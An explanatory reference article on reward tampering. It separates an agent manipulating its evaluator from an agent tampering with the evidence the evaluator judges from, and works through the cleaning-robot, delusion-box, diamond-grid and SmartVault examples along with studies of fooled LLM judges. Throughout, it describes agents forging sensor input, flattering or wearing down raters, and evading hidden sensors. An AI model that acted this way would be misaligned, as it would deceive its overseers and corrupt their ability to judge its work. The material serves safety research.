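# Manipulating an evaluator versus tampering with the evidence it judges from

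## The two failures and how to tell them apart

People who train or test an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, need to decide whether it did what they asked. They rarely see the result directly. Instead, they get test results and a log from a coding agent, camera footage from a robot, or a written report from a research assistant. A person or program then judges from this material whether the work succeeded.

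The chain from an agent's actions to its mark starts with the true outcome, the state in which the agent left the world. An evidence channel, such as a camera, a test suite or a logging program, turns that outcome into evidence. Evidence here means everything the judge receives about the outcome, such as images, logs, test results, transcripts and reports. The judge, or evaluator, is the person, model or program that turns the evidence into a verdict. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the verdict becomes a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the agent so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. This training favours whatever brings good verdicts, even when the outcomes are bad.

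An agent can win an undeserved verdict in two ways. In judge manipulation, the agent changes or exploits the judge's preferences, standards or reasoning, so that the judge misjudges the evidence it has. In input tampering, the agent changes the evidence channel, so that the evidence no longer reflects the outcome and even a careful judge can go wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition and uses the name "RF-input tampering" when the judge is a reward function (RF), the program that computes the reward. The distinction matters because a natural remedy for judge manipulation, bringing in a judge the agent cannot manipulate, may not fix input tampering, since the new judge still has to work from the same evidence.

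### Judges the agent has never met

A human who regularly rates an agent's work is part of the world the agent acts on. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. Such an assistant could raise its ratings by getting the user hooked on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) identifies the same risk in recommendation systems and proposes training the agent to ignore any effect on its reward that comes through changes in its users' preferences.

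Another cure is to take the verdict from a held-out judge, a human or model that the agent has had no chance to influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) illustrates the idea with a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago cannot change the number now if it obeys properly, but an agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write the number itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies a similar idea to AI systems that choose between possible futures. It proposes separating the human who evaluates a future from the humans who live in it, so that making the inhabitants easily satisfied cannot improve the evaluation.

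A modelled human judge is a learned or simulated stand-in that predicts the verdict a human would give on the same evidence. Cost alone was reason enough to build one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) dealt with agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would have been too expensive. The paper instead had people compare short video clips of the agent's behaviour, trained a reward predictor on the comparisons, and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward.

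The essay *human in the counterfactual loop* takes the idea further. Whenever the system needs a verdict, it flips a biased coin with, say, a 0.001% chance of heads, and consults a human if it lands heads. Whatever the result, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day, and could spend longer on each decision than a live overseer could.

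A judge can be modelled without being held out from the agent. The reward predictor of 2017 learned from people who were watching clips of the agent in training, so the agent's behaviour could still influence those people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a stricter design called "reward pretraining", in which engineers fix the reward function ahead of time, using data that do not depend on the agent's interaction with it. The drawback is that the reward function cannot learn anything more afterwards.

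*Human in the counterfactual loop* says that, with a strong predictor, any failure is either the predictor's mistake or one that human oversight would also have made. Problems with the evidence are of the second kind. If a forged photograph would have deceived the human, a faithful model of that human will accept it too.

### Four ways to pass a dirty room

The cleaning robot is a stock example in this field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes one that earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it might close its eyes. In the version used here, a camera on the wall takes one photograph when the robot reports that it has finished. A neural network trained on human inspectors' past ratings then predicts from the photograph whether an inspector would pass the room. The floor is still dirty, and the robot has at least four ways to try to get a pass.

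The robot can influence the real inspectors. Suppose they keep rating rooms and the engineers keep retraining the model on those ratings. The robot flatters the inspectors, or shows them a long run of slightly dirtier rooms until dust on the floor looks normal. If the model then predicts their ratings perfectly, it has learned their distorted standards. This kind of influence on the human feedback a judge learns from is called feedback tampering.

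It can leave the inspectors alone and look for a quirk in the model. For example, a certain pattern of coloured tape on the wall might push the model towards "pass", even though any human would see that the room is dirty.

It can stand a picture of a clean room in front of the lens.

Or it can sweep the dirt under the bed, out of the camera's view.

Spoiling the inspectors and exploiting the quirk are judge manipulation, while the picture and the swept dirt are failures of the evidence. Some people would classify the tape differently. An earlier version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues has almost the same example, in which a factory robot puts up coloured tape so that its neural-network reward function wrongly registers all the boxes as moved. They modelled it on an experiment in which tape on a stop sign caused a classifier to label it as a speed limit of 45. They classify the trick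 as input tampering, understandably, since it affects the network through its input. Here it counts as judge manipulation because the photograph still shows the dirt to anyone who can read it.

### Two swap tests

Sorting by label leads to disputes like this, so a procedure helps. The two tests below change one part at a time, as a mechanic does with a faulty machine. They are this reference's own and not a standard method from the literature.

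- **Swap the judge.** Keep the photograph exactly as it is and hand it to a sound judge whom the agent has never influenced. If the verdict changes, the judge was at fault.
- **Swap the evidence.** Keep the judge and hand it the photograph that an untouched channel would have produced of this same dirty room. If the verdict changes, the evidence was at fault.

The word "untouched" needs some care because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a camera with a picture in front of it still works properly. It shows whatever is in front of it. The picture breaks the relation between the photograph and the dirt, which is what the task is about. So the substitute photograph undoes whatever the robot did to hide or fake the state of the floor, and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, including the tape.

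| What the robot does | Sound judge, same photograph | Same judge, honest photograph | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the inspectors' standards | Verdict changes | No change | Judge |
| Puts up tape that exploits a quirk | Verdict changes | No change | Judge |
| Stands a picture before the lens | No change | Verdict changes | Evidence |
| Sweeps the dirt under the bed | No change | Verdict changes | Evidence |

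The entry for the swept dirt is the least certain. If the robot moved the dirt under the bed, undoing the move puts it back in view and the test works. But if the dirt was there all along and the robot just left it, the robot has tampered with nothing, and the photograph is accurate but incomplete. Neither swap then changes the verdict. An untouched channel gives the same photograph, and a more skilled evaluator would not help because no photograph taken from that wall shows the floor under the bed.

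The evaluator and the evidence can both be at fault at once. Suppose the picture in front of the camera is placed clumsily, so its edge shows, and the model misses the edge because its training photographs contained nothing like it. A competent inspector would notice the edge and fail the room, and the model itself would fail the room if given an honest photograph. Replacing either the evaluator or the evidence would therefore be enough to change the verdict.

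Conversely, both the judge and the evidence can be compromised without either swap alone changing the verdict. Suppose the robot uses a flawless picture and also puts up the tape, which stays in view whether or not the picture is there. A sound judge passes the room because of the picture, and the old judge with an honest photograph passes it because of the tape. Only a sound judge with an honest photograph gets the right answer. Two negative results therefore do not clear the agent, and a careful tester would also swap both at once.

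The tests can be applied to a real incident that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. Researchers trained a robot to grasp an object by having people judge, from a single camera view on a screen, whether it was holding the object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping. A view from the side would have exposed the trick, so the evidence was at fault. The judges may also have been at fault, since Everitt and colleagues, in their earlier version, describe the trick as one that works on a non-expert. The researchers fixed the evidence by adding visual cues that made depth easy to estimate.

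### Why the two get run together

In ordinary speech, both failures are "fooling the judge", and the agent gets the same reward for either, so the early literature often grouped them together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the single heading "reward hacking" to cover a robot's imperfect view of an office, learned reward functions that are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and physical interference with the sensor that counts the score.

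Kumar and colleagues deliberately treat the two failures as one. In their formalism, a single "corruption function" turns the true feedback into the feedback the agent observes. For the personal assistant, this function covers both the user's mental state and biases in the information available to the user. They argue that tampering with the function that computes the feedback is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step, as long as the observed feedback is identical. That seems right for predicting what an agent will learn, but it is too coarse for repairing the system. A corrupted inspector and a blocked lens can produce the same reward, but replacing the inspector only fixes the first problem. Their simulator is finer-grained than the formalism here, since it also lets the agent corrupt what the feedback provider sees.

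Messages are harder to classify because those aimed at the judge's reasoning arrive through the same channel as the evidence. An agent's account of what it did is evidence about the outcome, but it can also be an attempt to persuade the judge. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), rewriting agents' stated reasoning to fabricate progress raised the rate of false positives (failed work judged successful) by 20 to 30 percentage points when GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V were the judges. Judges with stronger visual reasoning were less affected because they relied more on the visual evidence.

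Human raters have a similar weakness. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate an AI's answer are partly predicting what will happen if they follow it, and that the answer itself can sway this prediction. They propose showing raters simulated outcomes before they rate. This protects the raters' reasoning by changing the evidence, which is one more reason the two failures are hard to separate in practice.

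The swap tests can also be applied to a misleading message. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) supplies a good case, though the experimenters wrote the message, not an agent. The judges were language models that could run code and query databases. In one example, a judge opened a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had migrated, but failed the run anyway because of a false note saying that a domain expert had found the work incomplete. It gave the run a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. Across four judges and five datasets, such notes overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge got right without them.

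A sound judge would have passed the migration with or without the note, so the judge was at fault. The original judge would also have passed it without the note, so if the note counts as evidence, the evidence was at fault too. "Both" is the correct answer, but it omits the most useful fact, that the 200 rows were in plain view throughout and a better judge would have been enough. Brown and colleagues found that the note had the most effect in the judge's standing instructions or in a closing message from the user, and roughly half as much in the middle of the agent's transcript. Keeping evidence separate from instructions therefore reduces the effect of a misleading message but doesn't eliminate it.

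### The claim in two strengths

The strong form of the claim is that a more accurate or more robust modelled judge fixes judge manipulation but leaves the incentive to tamper with the evidence fully intact. The argument for the second half is that a modelled judge works from the photograph. If the picture in front of the lens produces exactly the photograph that a clean room would have, the model must give both the same verdict, and so must the inspector it imitates. Imitating the inspectors more closely may even help the forger, since a forgery good enough to pass them will now reliably pass the model.

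The first half requires more than an accurate model of the inspectors. If the robot has already worn them down, an accurate model will reproduce their lowered standards, so the ratings must come from people the robot has never influenced. The model must also be robust to odd inputs, because the coloured tape exploits a flaw that the model has and the inspectors don't.

In the weaker form of the claim, a better judge helps against tampering only to the extent that the evidence still reveals the truth. Forgeries are often imperfect. The picture may have a visible edge or a wrong shadow, and an experienced inspector may refuse to pass any room based on one photograph. Christiano and colleagues list many ways a camera feed can be false: the data may not come from the camera, the camera may point at a moving picture, or the people in view may be actors. They add that such a scene looks normal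 only because someone did extra work to make it look that way. A judge who catches sloppy forgeries makes tampering harder, even if flawless ones still get through.

Some of the disagreement between the two forms comes from the ambiguity of "better." A judge can become better at predicting what the inspector would say, which doesn't help against a photograph that convinces the inspector. It can also become better than the inspector at reading photographs, which helps whenever the doctored photograph differs from an honest one in a detail that matters to the verdict. An experiment could tell the two forms apart by holding the tampering fixed, improving the judge in one of these senses at a time, and counting how many dirty rooms still pass.

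## What causal diagrams show about the two incentives

The argument that improving the judge does not remove the incentive to forge evidence goes back to a 2011 thought experiment. It predates the experiments on it, and theorists have stated it precisely enough to check.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave an idealised learning agent a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program. The action produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result.

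They then asked which kinds of agent would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it can program the box to deliver 1 for ever. Suppose it believes with probability p that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r without it. Using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so using the box is better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will therefore use it once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent, would find ways to control its reward channel.

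An agent that tries to predict its inputs also uses the box, to feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent with a fixed goal uses it if the box can produce observations that satisfy the goal sooner than real work could. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to keep using the box, because forged observations teach it nothing about the outside world.

The goal-seeking agent most closely resembles the cleaning robot with a picture in front of its lens. Its test for success never changes, but the test depends on observations that the agent itself supplies. The reinforcement-learning agent is a less clear example because it overwrites its reward as well as the evidence.

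Researchers had already written about tampering with the judge by then. Ring and Orseau wrote a companion paper on agents that modify their own code, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel machine, an agent that can rewrite any part of itself, including its reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's safeguard as having the agent evaluate every plan with its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by changing its future reward function to give higher rewards, because it still scores the plan with the current one. But Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not stop the agent from using the delusion box.

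*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) expresses the same asymmetry in formulas. A standard agent maximises Σ γ^k r_k, the sum of the rewards it will receive, where γ gives later rewards less weight. An agent with Schmidhuber's safeguard maximises Σ γ^k R_t(h_k), where h_k is its history of actions and observations up to step k and R_t is its reward function at the time it chooses. The standard agent can raise its sum by corrupting the observation, the reward function or the reward signal, while the safeguarded agent can do so only by corrupting the observation.

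### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Later work replaced these case-by-case arguments with causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, round chance nodes for events in the world, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for what the agent maximises, which here is reward. An arrow into a chance or utility node means causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

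In a causal diagram, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable (a reason to change it as a means to reward) only if the variable lies on a directed path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Otherwise, the agent either cannot affect the variable or gains nothing by affecting it.

The rule for when an agent has an incentive to control a variable changed over three papers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) required only a path from the variable to utility, so it counted anything the agent would benefit from controlling if it could. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this overstates the incentives because it includes events the agent cannot bring about. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) settled on a definition based on whether the agent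 can influence its utility through the variable. Their example is a system that recommends posts, where a post affects both the user's opinions and the number of clicks. The effect of the opinions can be isolated by keeping the post fixed and checking whether the user would click on it more or less often if a different post had shaped their opinions. If so, the system can gain clicks through the user's opinions.

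The rule is more reliable for ruling incentives out than for predicting them. An incentive requires a path, whatever the numbers in the problem, but a path only guarantees that some choice of numbers produces an incentive. For example, an agent has no reason to tamper if its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues also note that a diagram describes what a highly capable agent would gain, while a real agent's behaviour depends on its training algorithm, its data and even the random seed.

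When every path from a variable to reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can benefit from the variable only by learning from it, so its only incentive is to make the variable more informative.

### Two paths to the same reward

Everitt and colleagues write S for the true state of the world and O(S; Θ^O) for the observation, where Θ^O is whatever determines how the state turns into an observation, such as the direction of the camera and anything in front of it. The reward is R(O; Θ^R), where Θ^R is the settings of the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network that imitates an inspector. If the reward function learns from people, D is their feedback. So Θ^O describes the evidence channel, O is the evidence, and R with its settings Θ^R is the judge.

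The designer wants the agent to earn reward by improving the state, along the path action → S → O → reward. Two other paths are open to it:

- **Feedback path:** action → D → Θ^R → reward.
- **Input path:** action → Θ^O → O → reward.

These two paths share only their endpoints, so deleting an arrow inside one cannot close the other. This is the formal basis for the claim that repairing the evaluator does not remove the incentive to tamper with the evidence.

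The paths can still meet in practice. People often look at evidence before giving feedback, so if the agent has forged that evidence, the forgery corrupts D as well. Everitt and Hutter therefore count any corruption of what the human sees as corruption of the feedback. A forged clip can earn an undeserved reward now and also train the reward function to reward similar clips later.

The August 2019 version of the paper lists three kinds of tampering: with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its input. The 2021 version uses "reward function tampering" to cover feedback tampering too, because a reward function that people keep updating is the output of a learning process that includes the feedback.

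In the cleaning example, the coloured tape changes the state in a way that the judge misreads. The agent gets its reward along the path the designer intended, and Θ^R is unchanged, so the example fits neither undesired path. Everitt and colleagues use a separate term, "reward gaming", for exploiting a mistake in the reward function without changing the process that computes the reward. Protecting the feedback does not fix such mistakes.

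### Cutting the feedback path

The 2019 version uses a small grid to illustrate feedback tampering. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area, and it can ask either an expert or a fool how much the user values each kind of object. The expert correctly answers +1 or −1, while the fool always answers +1. A naive reward model treats either answer as correct. Suppose the user values diamonds at +1 and rocks at −1. An agent that asks the fool and then delivers a diamond and a rock earns a reward of 2, but the user values the result at 0.

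A learning process is uninfluenceable if its expected conclusion is the same whatever the agent does. One way to achieve this is to make the reward depend directly on the user's real preferences, Θ*, which the agent never observes. The 2019 version calls this uninfluenceable reward modelling, and the later one calls it direct learning. The feedback D is then only evidence about Θ*. In the diagram, every path from D to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only incentive for changing the feedback is to make it more informative.

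Probability theory gives the same result. The agent's future belief about Θ*, averaged over everything it might hear, equals its present belief, whichever policy it follows. It therefore cannot plan to become convinced that rocks are good. An agent that knows the fool always says +1 learns nothing from the fool and goes to the expert. But the designer has to specify how likely each answer is under each possible preference, and if the designer makes the fool as credible as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

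In counterfactual reward modelling, the designer picks a safe policy, and the agent predicts what feedback that policy would have received. The predicted feedback trains the reward function, which then scores what the agent actually did. If the safe policy walks only through the left half of the grid, where it can meet the expert but not the fool, the reward function learns from the expert. It works like a held-out judge, because the agent's real conversations with the fool cannot change the feedback that a different policy would have received. The agent therefore gains nothing from flattery or pressure. The method needs an accurate model of what would have happened under the safe policy, and good reason to believe that policy is safe.

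Everitt and colleagues draw both methods with a reward that depends on the true state S, so their diagrams contain no evidence to forge. In practice, a judge rarely has access to S. If the reward depends on the observation O instead, it becomes R(O; Θ*) for direct learning, or R(O; Θ̃) for the counterfactual method, where Θ̃ is the reward function learned from the hypothetical feedback. The agent can no longer steer Θ* or Θ̃ in its favor. But O still depends on Θ^O, which the agent can change, so the input path is unchanged.

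| Design | Feedback path | Input path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function learns naively and reads observations | Open | Open |
| Direct or counterfactual learning, reward reads observations | Incentive to learn only | Open |
| Correct reward function, frozen in advance, reads observations | Closed | Open |
| Reward function learns naively and reads the agent's beliefs about the state | Open | Incentive to learn only |

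The bottom row shows the effect of a remedy described below. The independence holds in both directions, because a designer can remove the incentive to tamper with the evidence without making the feedback any less corruptible.

### One real diamond or four fake ones

An open path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues show an actual incentive with another version of the grid. The reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks, but the reward function now takes as input only a view of the tiles around the agent, four of them in the 2021 version. Special tiles elsewhere on the grid set Θ^O. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to the view, and the fake diamonds stay in view wherever the agent goes.

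There is one real diamond, so honest work can earn at most 1 per step. An agent that fills its view with fakes and then goes to the goal area can earn up to 4. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and delivering the real diamond takes 10. An honest agent then earns 1 for each of the remaining 90 steps, or 90 in total. An agent that takes 30 steps to collect the fakes and reach the goal area earns 4 for each of the remaining 70, or 280. Using fakes earns more even if the preparations take 77 steps.

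Repairing the judge completely would mean fixing the reward function at +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, exactly as the user wishes, and making it impossible to alter. The forger's total would still be 280, and the best policy would be the same as before. The forger could not have gained by altering the reward function anyway, because with four tiles in view and at most 1 point per tile, no setting of the weights gives more than 4 points. Using a perfect model of the user that sees the same four tiles and counts the diamonds in them would make no difference either.

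A more knowledgeable judge reduces the advantage of forging. Suppose the judge knows that the grid contains a single diamond and rejects any view with more. Four fakes now earn nothing, while one fake earns a reward of 1 per step, the same as the real diamond. The agent then takes whichever route is quicker. If one fake takes 6 steps and the real diamond takes 10, forging earns 94 and honest work earns 90. The judge's knowledge has cut the advantage of forging from 190 to 4, a large improvement, but the agent still delivers no diamond.

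### Giving the judge more than the current view

Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies that change the reward function's input. One is a history-based reward, which is computed from everything the agent has done and observed. In the grid, that history includes the step onto the fake-diamond tile, so a reward function that accounts for the tile's effect can discount the diamond that appears afterwards.

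To measure how well an agent's goals match its designer's, Everitt and Hutter use a definition that shows why this can work. Let u(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and for each history h let ũ(h) = E[u(s) | h], the expected true value given everything in the record. By the law of total expectation, the average of ũ(h) over possible histories equals the average of u(s) for any policy. An agent that maximises ũ therefore maximises the true value and cannot gain from forgery on average. But the expectation must reflect how the world works, including how every kind of tampering affects the observations. Someone has to build that knowledge into the reward function, and the record must contain the agent's actions in a form the agent cannot edit.

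A belief-based reward goes further and depends on the agent's own belief about the state. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* and observed that people do something similar. His dogs were out of sight, but he was content because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. An agent that has just taped a diamond to its lens still believes the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward.

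Hibbard worked this out for a toy world with three hidden true-or-false variables, which step through a nearly regular cycle with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of them and scores a point when its guess matches the third. It can overwrite its observations at any time, but this earns no points, because the score depends on a variable in its model. Overwriting them also makes its guesses less accurate, because the agent can no longer notice a slip. Hibbard proved that this agent leaves its observations alone. He acknowledged three limits. The result rests on examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents. The designer must describe the thing to be valued well enough for the description to match something in a model that the agent has yet to learn. And in a world without random slips, an agent that had learned the cycle would not need to keep looking,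 so it would place no extra value on unaltered observations.

Everitt and colleagues add practical conditions. People may be unable to interpret the agent's beliefs, and the way the agent represents them may change as it learns. The reward must also depend on beliefs about real diamonds rather than pictures of them, but the agent's model may not clearly distinguish the two. The model must also be accurate. Hibbard concedes this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than a delusion box, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

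Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs need not have a reason to tamper with them, for example by persuading itself that the diamond is in place. Whether it does depends on which beliefs it uses to score its plans. The agents they describe choose a plan by predicting future states and scoring those states with their present beliefs. Such an agent would give a low score to a plan to delude itself, because it can foresee that the goal area will still be empty. An agent that instead predicted its own future state of mind, and scored that, would have a reason to delude itself.

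The reply seems right for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, but it is less secure elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues say the question may be subtler for model-free agents, which learn which actions bring reward without building such a model. Even in an agent with a model, the part that picks plans may find errors in the part that predicts their results, though Everitt and colleagues expect this mostly to make the agent ineffective. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out that some utility functions directly reward self-delusion, so making utility depend on an internal state is no guarantee against it.

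### When the judge has its own camera

The agent in the grid and its reward function receive the same observation, so forging it can also hide information from the agent. Every fake diamond covers a tile that the agent might need to see, so the agent would do well to scout the route to the goal and memorise it before picking up any fakes. In the diagram, this drawback appears as arrows from the observation to the agent's later actions. Because the agent uses the observation to choose those actions, it has some reason not to corrupt it.

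If the judge has its own camera, the agent can completely ruin the judge's view and still navigate. Everitt and colleagues say that nothing then prevents it from doing so. This arrangement is normal when the judge is a separate human or a model of one. In the cleaning example, the modelled inspector judges from a photograph taken by a wall camera, while the robot steers by its own sensors. An agent may find it harder to fool a camera whose picture it never sees, but its incentive to do so is the same.

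A separate judge also makes the belief-based remedy harder to apply, because the modelled inspector has no access to the robot's beliefs about the floor. Imitating a person more faithfully would not give the inspector that access.

A judge that keeps learning has one remaining defence against an agent that tampers with its evidence. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that controls what its reward function observes but not the feedback that trains the reward function. When a person who can see that things are going badly reports this, the reward function learns to give the deceptive observations a low score, and the agent must either do something useful or find a new deception. How far this reduces the incentive to tamper depends on how fast the reward function learns and how easily the agent can find new deceptions. The defence requires a person who can see more than the reward function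 observes and a judge that still accepts corrections, so a designer who freezes the judge to protect it from feedback tampering gives up this defence.

### Is input tampering a kind of gaming?

Everitt and colleagues remark that one can view input tampering as a special case of reward gaming. The reward function in the grid rewards the sight of diamonds without checking whether they are real, and the agent exploits this. On this view, every successful forgery exposes a mistake in the judge, so there seems to be no distinction between a bad judge and bad evidence.

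The distinction still holds, but it depends on what the judge can read. If the judge sees four diamonds and has the information that only one exists, it could have withheld the reward, so it is partly at fault. If it sees only one perfect fake, no judge limited to that view could have done better, and it is odd to call a reward function mistaken when no revision would help. The same fake becomes detectable again if the judge also receives the history of the agent's steps, so a judge that ignores this history is at fault in a way that a judge without it was not.

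The distinction also matters in practice because belief-based rewards help against input tampering but not against other gaming. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a lift that gets more reward the less time people spend waiting for it. The lift picks everyone up quickly and never lets them off. This involves no false evidence, so the lift would still get full reward even if the reward function had accurate information about where every passenger was.

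## Why a perfect model of a human judge can still be deceived

The reward function in the grid could do little more than count diamonds. A person looking at the same view would bring far more knowledge to it, and so would a good model of that person. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written by Christiano and colleagues for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, describes a case where even that knowledge is not enough.

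### The vault and the diamond

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its sensors and machinery work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then compares many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage scores well.

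The model that predicts people's opinions stands in for a human judge, and the footage is its evidence. Some high-scoring plans stop the robber. Others let the robber leave with the diamond but put a convincing fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture. Plans get the same score if their footage looks the same.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor could hardly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft unless its internal computation somehow represented the fake or the tampering. They call this information latent knowledge because it is inside the predictor but does not appear in the footage. They propose training a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter correctly answered "no", the owner could reject the plan without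 understanding how the theft worked.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

People can only train the reporter on situations they understand, because they have to supply the correct answers. The obvious approach is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, and hope it stays honest in hard ones.

Two kinds of reporter would answer the easy cases correctly. A "direct translator" reports the predictor's own model of the world in human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person who saw the predicted footage and the actions would believe. When the vault visibly stops a robber, both answer that the diamond is safe. When the robber swaps it for a perfect fake, the translator answers that it is not safe, but the simulator still answers that it is. The simulator gets this wrong even though it has access to the same internal state as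 the translator, because it ignores whatever the person would not have seen.

People wrote the training answers, so simulating people is in a sense exactly the task. Christiano and colleagues note that any human mistake in those answers favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake, while the translator is penalised for answering correctly. If the answers contain no mistakes, the two score equally, and it is unclear which one training would produce.

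In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of both points using causal influence diagrams. Their theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which do as well as possible on their training objective however the environment shifts. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and it would not apply to a method that favoured honest reporters, though Friedl and colleagues do not offer one.

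Making a model predict a human judge more accurately does not correct the judge's mistakes, because the model can be right more often than the judge only by disagreeing with them. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 23% of cases, and a model of that judge disagrees with them on 2%. The model's error rate must then lie between 21% and 25%. A perfect model would have an error rate of exactly 23% and make the same mistakes on the same cases.

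### Aiming higher than an ordinary person

One could instead train the reporter to match a better judge. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and supply the answers used for training. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer would then answer wrongly and be penalized in training.

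But a reporter that reasons with human concepts more thoroughly than the observer would check all hundred vulnerabilities and answer correctly, still without reporting what the predictor knows. It would fail once the AI used something no human knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the humans AI assistants that help them do science. The reporter would then catch more tampering, but an AI that knows more than the assisted humans can still tamper in ways the reporter misses.

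The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which was to train on the answers of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), and hope that the model continues the series to the truth. The model may instead learn to imitate some H(M), an evaluator more careful than any in training but still possible to deceive. Labelling each answer with its evaluator's number might prevent this, but the model could then respond badly to a number that never occurred in training, because such a number most likely appeared by accident.

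Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried something close to the labelled version in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. They deliberately made the reward faulty, so that the model was also rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers. The size of this extra reward depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, and a label in the prompt gave the level of suggestibility. At test time, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level that never appeared in training.

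The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. That average combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the label and three in which it did not. The result is encouraging for repairing judges, but the sum and the user's answer were both visible, so the task required only a stricter standard. Describing a stricter evaluator to the vault's reporter would not add any information to the footage.

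The judge can also be at fault in the vault example. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, the person sees the proposed actions as well as the footage, so an expert on transistors might recognise the attack from the actions. If so, the judge would be at fault under the swap test. The evidence alone is to blame only when nothing in it, including the record of actions, distinguishes a theft from a night without one.

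### Holding back some of the sensors

If the footage is not enough, the owner can install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they call this approach "at best an empirical contingency" because it may stop working as the AI's plans become more sophisticated. They also don't want to have to keep adding sensors to guard against the AI that is supposed to protect the diamond.

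A cleverer proposal is to hold some sensors out. The designers train the predictor on the main camera only, and give readings from other cameras or microphones to the people who write the training answers. Suppose the main camera shows a quiet room while a hidden microphone picks up breaking glass. The people writing the answers say that something is wrong, and a reporter that simulates someone who saw only the main camera answers incorrectly. This seems to give the direct translator the advantage it needs.

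The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how adding sensors could fail. Training might produce a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of every sensor and what a person would infer from them all. This need not take much more computation than before. The AI might detect the extra sensors, or guess where they are from what it knows of their owners' past behaviour. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can predict what the sensor would have recorded and include that in what the simulated person sees. The search would then favour plans that fool all the sensors at once.

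Designers could also keep the held-out readings away from training altogether and use them only as an alarm. Training would not reward a plan for fooling the hidden microphone, so a clumsy plan would set off the alarm. Some plans would still fool it by accident, since a good fake diamond looks right to every camera in the room. If the designers adjust the system and try again each time the alarm sounds, they gradually select for systems that do not set it off.

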